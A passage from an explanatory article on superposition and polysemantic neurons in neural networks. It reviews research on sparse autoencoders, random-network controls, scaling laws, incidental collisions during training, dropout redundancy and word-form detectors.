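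- **Editing.** They altered units to change one fact about, say, Paris (the country it is in) and leave others alone (the language people speak there). The score was 0.73, against 0.72.

High scores can't show that the directions are right if random directions do this well. But the result is less damaging than it seems, because these directions are not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets training turn a direction by 37°, which leaves 0.8 of the original plus 0.6 of a perpendicular component that training has added. That 0.6 is large, since two random directions in this experiment's 2,304-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines which texts activate a unit, which is what the interpretability test measures.

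When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained variance dropped to 58 percent and the editing score to around 0.6. In a separate test, they fixed the encoder, and only about 30 percent of the units scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 of the paper's statistical comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

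The probing result is perhaps the most useful warning. The best unit in a dictionary of fixed random directions could predict a property about as well as the best unit in a trained dictionary. Among tens of thousands of units, a few will match almost any property by chance. This objection applies less to the Arabic unit, because Bricken and colleagues examined both the texts that activate it and its effect on the model's output.

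### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs normally, but on language models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers. The models came from the open Pythia family and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A separate language model described a sample of the SAEs' units, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. In many cases, the scores for these judgements were similar for random and trained models, especially the larger ones.

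A random model can't have learned what Arabic is, but each token still enters it as its own vector, and random weights mostly preserve the differences between tokens. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a token received a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the SAEs were detecting which token was present. The units in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

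Bricken and colleagues had already run a control of this kind in 2023, by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They too found many units for single tokens. They could not make sense of the other units, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code. Heap and colleagues agree that the scores separate random from trained models better when the models are small. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found more in a trained model than in a random one, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

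The random models raise a different difficulty for the superposition argument. Such a model has tens of thousands of possible tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so if each token has a direction, the directions must overlap even without training. Even if an SAE correctly identified more directions than dimensions in the activations, this would not show that the network gained anything from learning to store features that way.

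### Evidence from larger models

Another line of evidence comes from how language models improve with size, and doesn't use SAEs. Larger models predict text better, and their loss falls along a regular curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition helps to explain this curve. They trained a version of the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition* in which some features are more common than others, and adjusted the training to make superposition weak or strong. With weak superposition, the network dropped the rarer features, and how fast the loss fell with the number of dimensions m depended on how common the dropped features were. The network represented all the features when superposition was strong, and the loss then fell roughly as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies.

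In m dimensions, a unit vector's squared inner products with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m. If the loss comes mainly from squared interference, doubling the width m should halve the loss.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the curve L = C/mᵅ + L₀, where m is model width and L₀ is the loss that more width can't remove, to the losses of four families of language models. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. They also measured the overlaps between directions in the output head, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m.

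The agreement is encouraging, but it supports a narrower claim than the one about neurons. The exponent describes the loss of the whole model, and wider models are usually deeper too, so some of the improvement may come from depth. At least one other theory also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the output head, which must have more directions than dimensions because there are more tokens than dimensions. They did not measure how features are stored in the model's internal layers of neurons, where researchers find polysemantic neurons.

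### SAEs in late 2026

By 2024 researchers had applied SAEs to models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so size has not been the main obstacle. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists remaining problems that include units that are never active, duplicates, splitting, and dictionaries that vary with the random starting state of training. Some features may not fit the method at all. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models represent days of the week and months as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture, though it is disputed whether the circle is one feature or several. They nevertheless find SAEs useful in particular settings for detecting a concept in a model's activations or changing the model's behaviour, neither of which requires a complete or unique dictionary.

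In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who has co-authored several papers on SAEs, said their team at Google DeepMind had moved towards safety problems in current models that let researchers test whether a method helps. Barez and colleagues distinguish this pragmatic approach from an ambitious one, which aims to completely understand a network's mechanisms.

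## Can neurons become polysemantic for other reasons?

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even in a layer that is not in superposition. The directions that represent the features may not line up with individual neurons, two features may have ended up on the same neuron by accident, or the training objective may favour an ambiguous neuron over a precise one. Some neurons may also look polysemantic only because of the inputs researchers use to test them. Most of these explanations can hold alongside superposition, even in the same layer, so it is hard to say how much polysemanticity is due to superposition.

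### Features at an angle to the neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only "cat" and "car". If the features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. But the inner product of the directions is still zero, so the features don't interfere, and rotating the activations back recovers the original values exactly. Because of cases like this, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions rather than by how neurons respond. Under this definition, the rotated features are not in superposition, though other features in the same layer could still overlap.

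A word embedding has no privileged basis, so nothing discourages rotation there. ReLU makes rotation harder because activations can't fall below zero. A car would produce (0, 0.71) instead of (−0.71, 0.71), and this does overlap with the direction for "cat". If features only raise activations from zero, two features that share a neuron always have a positive inner product, because no term in the sum is negative. Rotation alone therefore can't explain a ReLU neuron that outputs zero until a cat or a car appears. It can explain more if the neuron is normally active, so that a feature can lower its activation, or if the layer, like those in GPT-2, uses a smoother function than ReLU that lets small negative values through.

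Even with ReLU, a network gains little by undoing the rotation when features are sparse. From the activations h₁ and h₂, the next layer can compute "cat" as 1.41h₁ and "car" as 1.41(h₂ − h₁), and both values are correct as long as only one feature is present. When both are present with strength 1, which is rare if they are sparse, the activations are (0, 1.41), and the next layer wrongly computes 2 for "car" and 0 for "cat".

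Mixed neurons can also be useful in themselves. A layer can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that each neuron responds to both.

### Collisions at the start of training

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, as Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023). Training starts from random weights, so every feature begins with a stronger connection to some neurons than to others. If training strengthens each feature's strongest connection at the expense of the rest, the feature tends to end up on the neuron it was most strongly connected to at the start. Two features may end up on the same neuron this way.

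Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in a version of the original toy model with at least as many neurons as features. Each input contains exactly one feature, with strength 1, and the output is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx). Like the original, the model is a tied autoencoder, which stores and rebuilds the features with the same weights, but training also applies an L1 penalty to the activations of the hidden neurons. When only feature i is present, these activations are simply the entries of its direction Wᵢ, so the loss is

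L = Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λΣₖ|Wᵢₖ|]

where Wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k. Each term acts on the weights like a force. The first stretches every direction towards length 1, so that the model rebuilds the feature at full strength. The second pushes two directions apart if their inner product is positive. The third, the penalty, pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength, however large the weight is.

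Stretching and the penalty together have a winner-take-all effect on each feature's weights. Up to constant factors, a weight of size w changes at the rate (1 − |Wᵢ|²)w − λ, so it grows if it is above λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) and shrinks if it is below. If λ = 0.01 and |Wᵢ|² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. Once |Wᵢ|² reaches 0.98, the threshold is 0.5, so the larger weight also shrinks unless it has grown past 0.5. Eventually only one weight is left, and the feature has a single neuron.

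Two features collide if their largest weights are on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the inner product is positive, training pushes both weights to shrink, and at least one of the features ends up with its largest weight on another neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call this a malign collision. In a benign collision the weights have opposite signs, so the inner product is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing pushes the features onto separate neurons. The neuron ends up with a weight of about 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. The original toy model stored two features in one dimension in the same way, but it had too few dimensions to give each feature its own. In a benign collision, two separate neurons would give the same loss.

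The number of polysemantic neurons is easy to estimate. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The largest weights of a pair fall on the same neuron with probability 1/m and have opposite signs with probability ½, so we should expect about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × ½ ≈ n²/4m

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is about 64 with 256 neurons and about 4 with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this trend, with a constant close to ¼. The estimate falls below one only when m exceeds n²/4, which for 256 features means more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. Widening the layer is an expensive cure.

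The setting is artificial in ways that matter. Few networks are trained with an L1 penalty on their activations, as Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge, though the later *What Causes Polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. The hidden neurons in the 2023 model also have no ReLU, which is why one neuron can signal two features with positive and negative values. The cat-and-car neuron activates positively for both, so later layers would need another way to tell them apart. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that later layers could use context if the two features never occur in the same context.

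A further objection, from a reader's comment on *Incidental polysemanticity*, is that no training input in the paper's model contains two features, so sharing a neuron never causes an error. The reader predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and probably disappear, if features were active independently and often enough. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, though it would be good to test how much this matters. The model gives the reply some support. Once two features have settled on one neuron, giving one of them a small weight δ on a spare neuron changes the output only in proportion to δ², while the penalty rises in proportion to δ, so training doesn't easily separate them. But if the features occur together, training might still separate them before they settle on the same neuron.

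Incidental polysemanticity can occur with or without a shortage of neurons, and Lecomte and colleagues present it as a second cause. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, the two features in a benign collision count as being in superposition, because their directions overlap and a decoder can recover both. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the layer as a whole represents more features than it has neurons, which a benign collision doesn't require.

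Noise may also make neurons polysemantic by favoring redundancy, according to Marshall and Kirchner (2024) in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*. Some networks train with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. If only one neuron represents a feature, the network loses that feature whenever dropout removes the neuron, so spreading each feature over several neurons is safer. With 512 neurons and 256 features, spreading each feature over four neurons gives the average neuron two features, even though there are twice as many neurons as features. Marshall and Kirchner found that more dropout made the activations of an image network more redundant, but they measured whole layers and did not count polysemantic neurons. Redundancy uses up the space that superposition saves, but a network can combine the two.

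### When an ambiguous neuron predicts better

While trying to build language models without polysemantic neurons, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic forced the activations to be sparse during training, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That limit rules out superposition, because the network can no longer spread a feature over a combination of neurons. Individual neurons still responded to several features, so superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemanticity.

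They explain why using an example with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each predicts a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. It equals −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives the correct token.

| The neuron fires for | Probability of the correct token | Average loss |
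|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ¼ | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| A | 1 for A, ⅓ for the others | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | ½ | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The polysemantic neuron does better because it divides the inputs in half, so it carries more information about the next token than a neuron that is inactive three quarters of the time. This advantage would disappear if training minimised the squared error of the four predicted probabilities, because a neuron that fires only for A and one that fires for A and B would both give an error of 0.5.

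This explanation excludes superposition for the features involved. When the neuron fires, no decoder can determine whether A or B was present, so the network has not stored them separately. But the explanation still depends on a shortage of neurons, because with four neurons each feature could have its own.

Bricken and colleagues had expected models without superposition to perform worse but still be valuable for research. After these experiments, they judged the approach "non-viable" for language models and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are trained on squared error, a loss that doesn't reward merging features in the same way.

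About a year earlier, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had obtained a more hopeful result in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. (Jermyn and Schiefer also co-wrote the later paper.) They used a random matrix to compress 512 sparse features into 64 numbers, then trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two.

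The monosemantic neurons had negative constants. Jermyn and colleagues could steer training towards the monosemantic solutions at any learning rate by starting all the constants near −1. Even these networks had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which mainly adjusted how confident the output was. On a second task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss.

The two results are compatible. Jermyn and colleagues used squared error and needed more neurons than features to give every feature its own neuron, whereas language models train on cross-entropy and probably have far more useful features than neurons. But the 2022 experiment shows that a shortage of neurons can't be the only cause of polysemanticity. Networks of the same size, trained on the same task to the same loss, differed greatly in how polysemantic they were, so some of the neuron sharing came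 from how training proceeded.

### Neurons that respond to words

Researchers may also be misclassifying some neurons as polysemantic. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers appears to represent two meanings, but it may only detect the word. To find out how common this is, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design, varying whether the target words were the same and whether their meanings were the same. If overlap in active neurons reflects meaning, two synonyms should activate more similar sets of neurons than "bank" does in its two senses.

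The opposite was true in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The word's effect weakened in later layers but never vanished. It also appeared in sparse autoencoders for two smaller models. Depending on the layer, between 18 and 36 percent of the units active for an ambiguous word blended its two senses. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large gave similar figures.

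Not every such unit detects a particular word. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is active on 47.5 percent of inputs and fails to distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot" and "church". They conclude that it encodes word form, but it responds to too many words to identify any one of them.

Ait Hou and Hwa then adjusted a standard polysemanticity score to account for word detectors in GPT-2. In one middle layer, 6.5 percent of the neurons originally flagged as polysemantic lost the label, and the average across layers was 10.4 percent. They call this a conservative lower bound because the adjustment covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The share is still modest, given that they attribute "a substantial portion" of measured polysemanticity to word identity. Shared words also can't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. The finding doesn't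 rule out superposition, as Ait Hou and Hwa accept. For example, a layer could hold more word detectors than it has neurons.

The choice of texts can mislead researchers in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. People looked at the sentences that most activated one coordinate of its final layer, and their descriptions of that coordinate were incompatible across three collections of text. They also found patterns for 82 percent of random directions, compared with 80 percent of the model's own coordinates. The meanings people see in such sentences are therefore weak evidence about what a neuron represents, whether they see one meaning or several.

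### Telling the causes apart

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. But the causes have different consequences, so experiments could in principle tell them apart.

Rotation could not explain a single decoder recovering 600 independent features from a layer of 512 neurons. It would be the better explanation if 512 or fewer directions at right angles captured everything that later layers use. For an ambiguous neuron, the test is whether the other neurons in its layer resolve the ambiguity. Nothing separates A from B in the one-neuron example, but the 512-neuron language model does separate Arabic from the languages that share a neuron with it.

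Lecomte and colleagues propose a procedure for removing incidental polysemanticity that could also be used to test for it. A researcher duplicates a polysemantic neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and continues training. Lecomte and colleagues hope that each copy would then come to represent one feature. If that happened and the loss stayed the same, sharing the neuron was unnecessary. If the loss fell further than it does with the same amount of extra training and no duplicate, sharing had kept the loss higher, as we would expect under superposition.

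The remaining causes can be tested with simpler comparisons. Training the same network with and without dropout would show how much of the polysemanticity comes from redundancy, and testing neurons on texts that share no words would remove the effect of word form. Incidental sharing may be the hardest cause to identify in an existing model, because it depends on the starting weights. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether researchers could recognise it from the finished network alone or would also need a record of its training.
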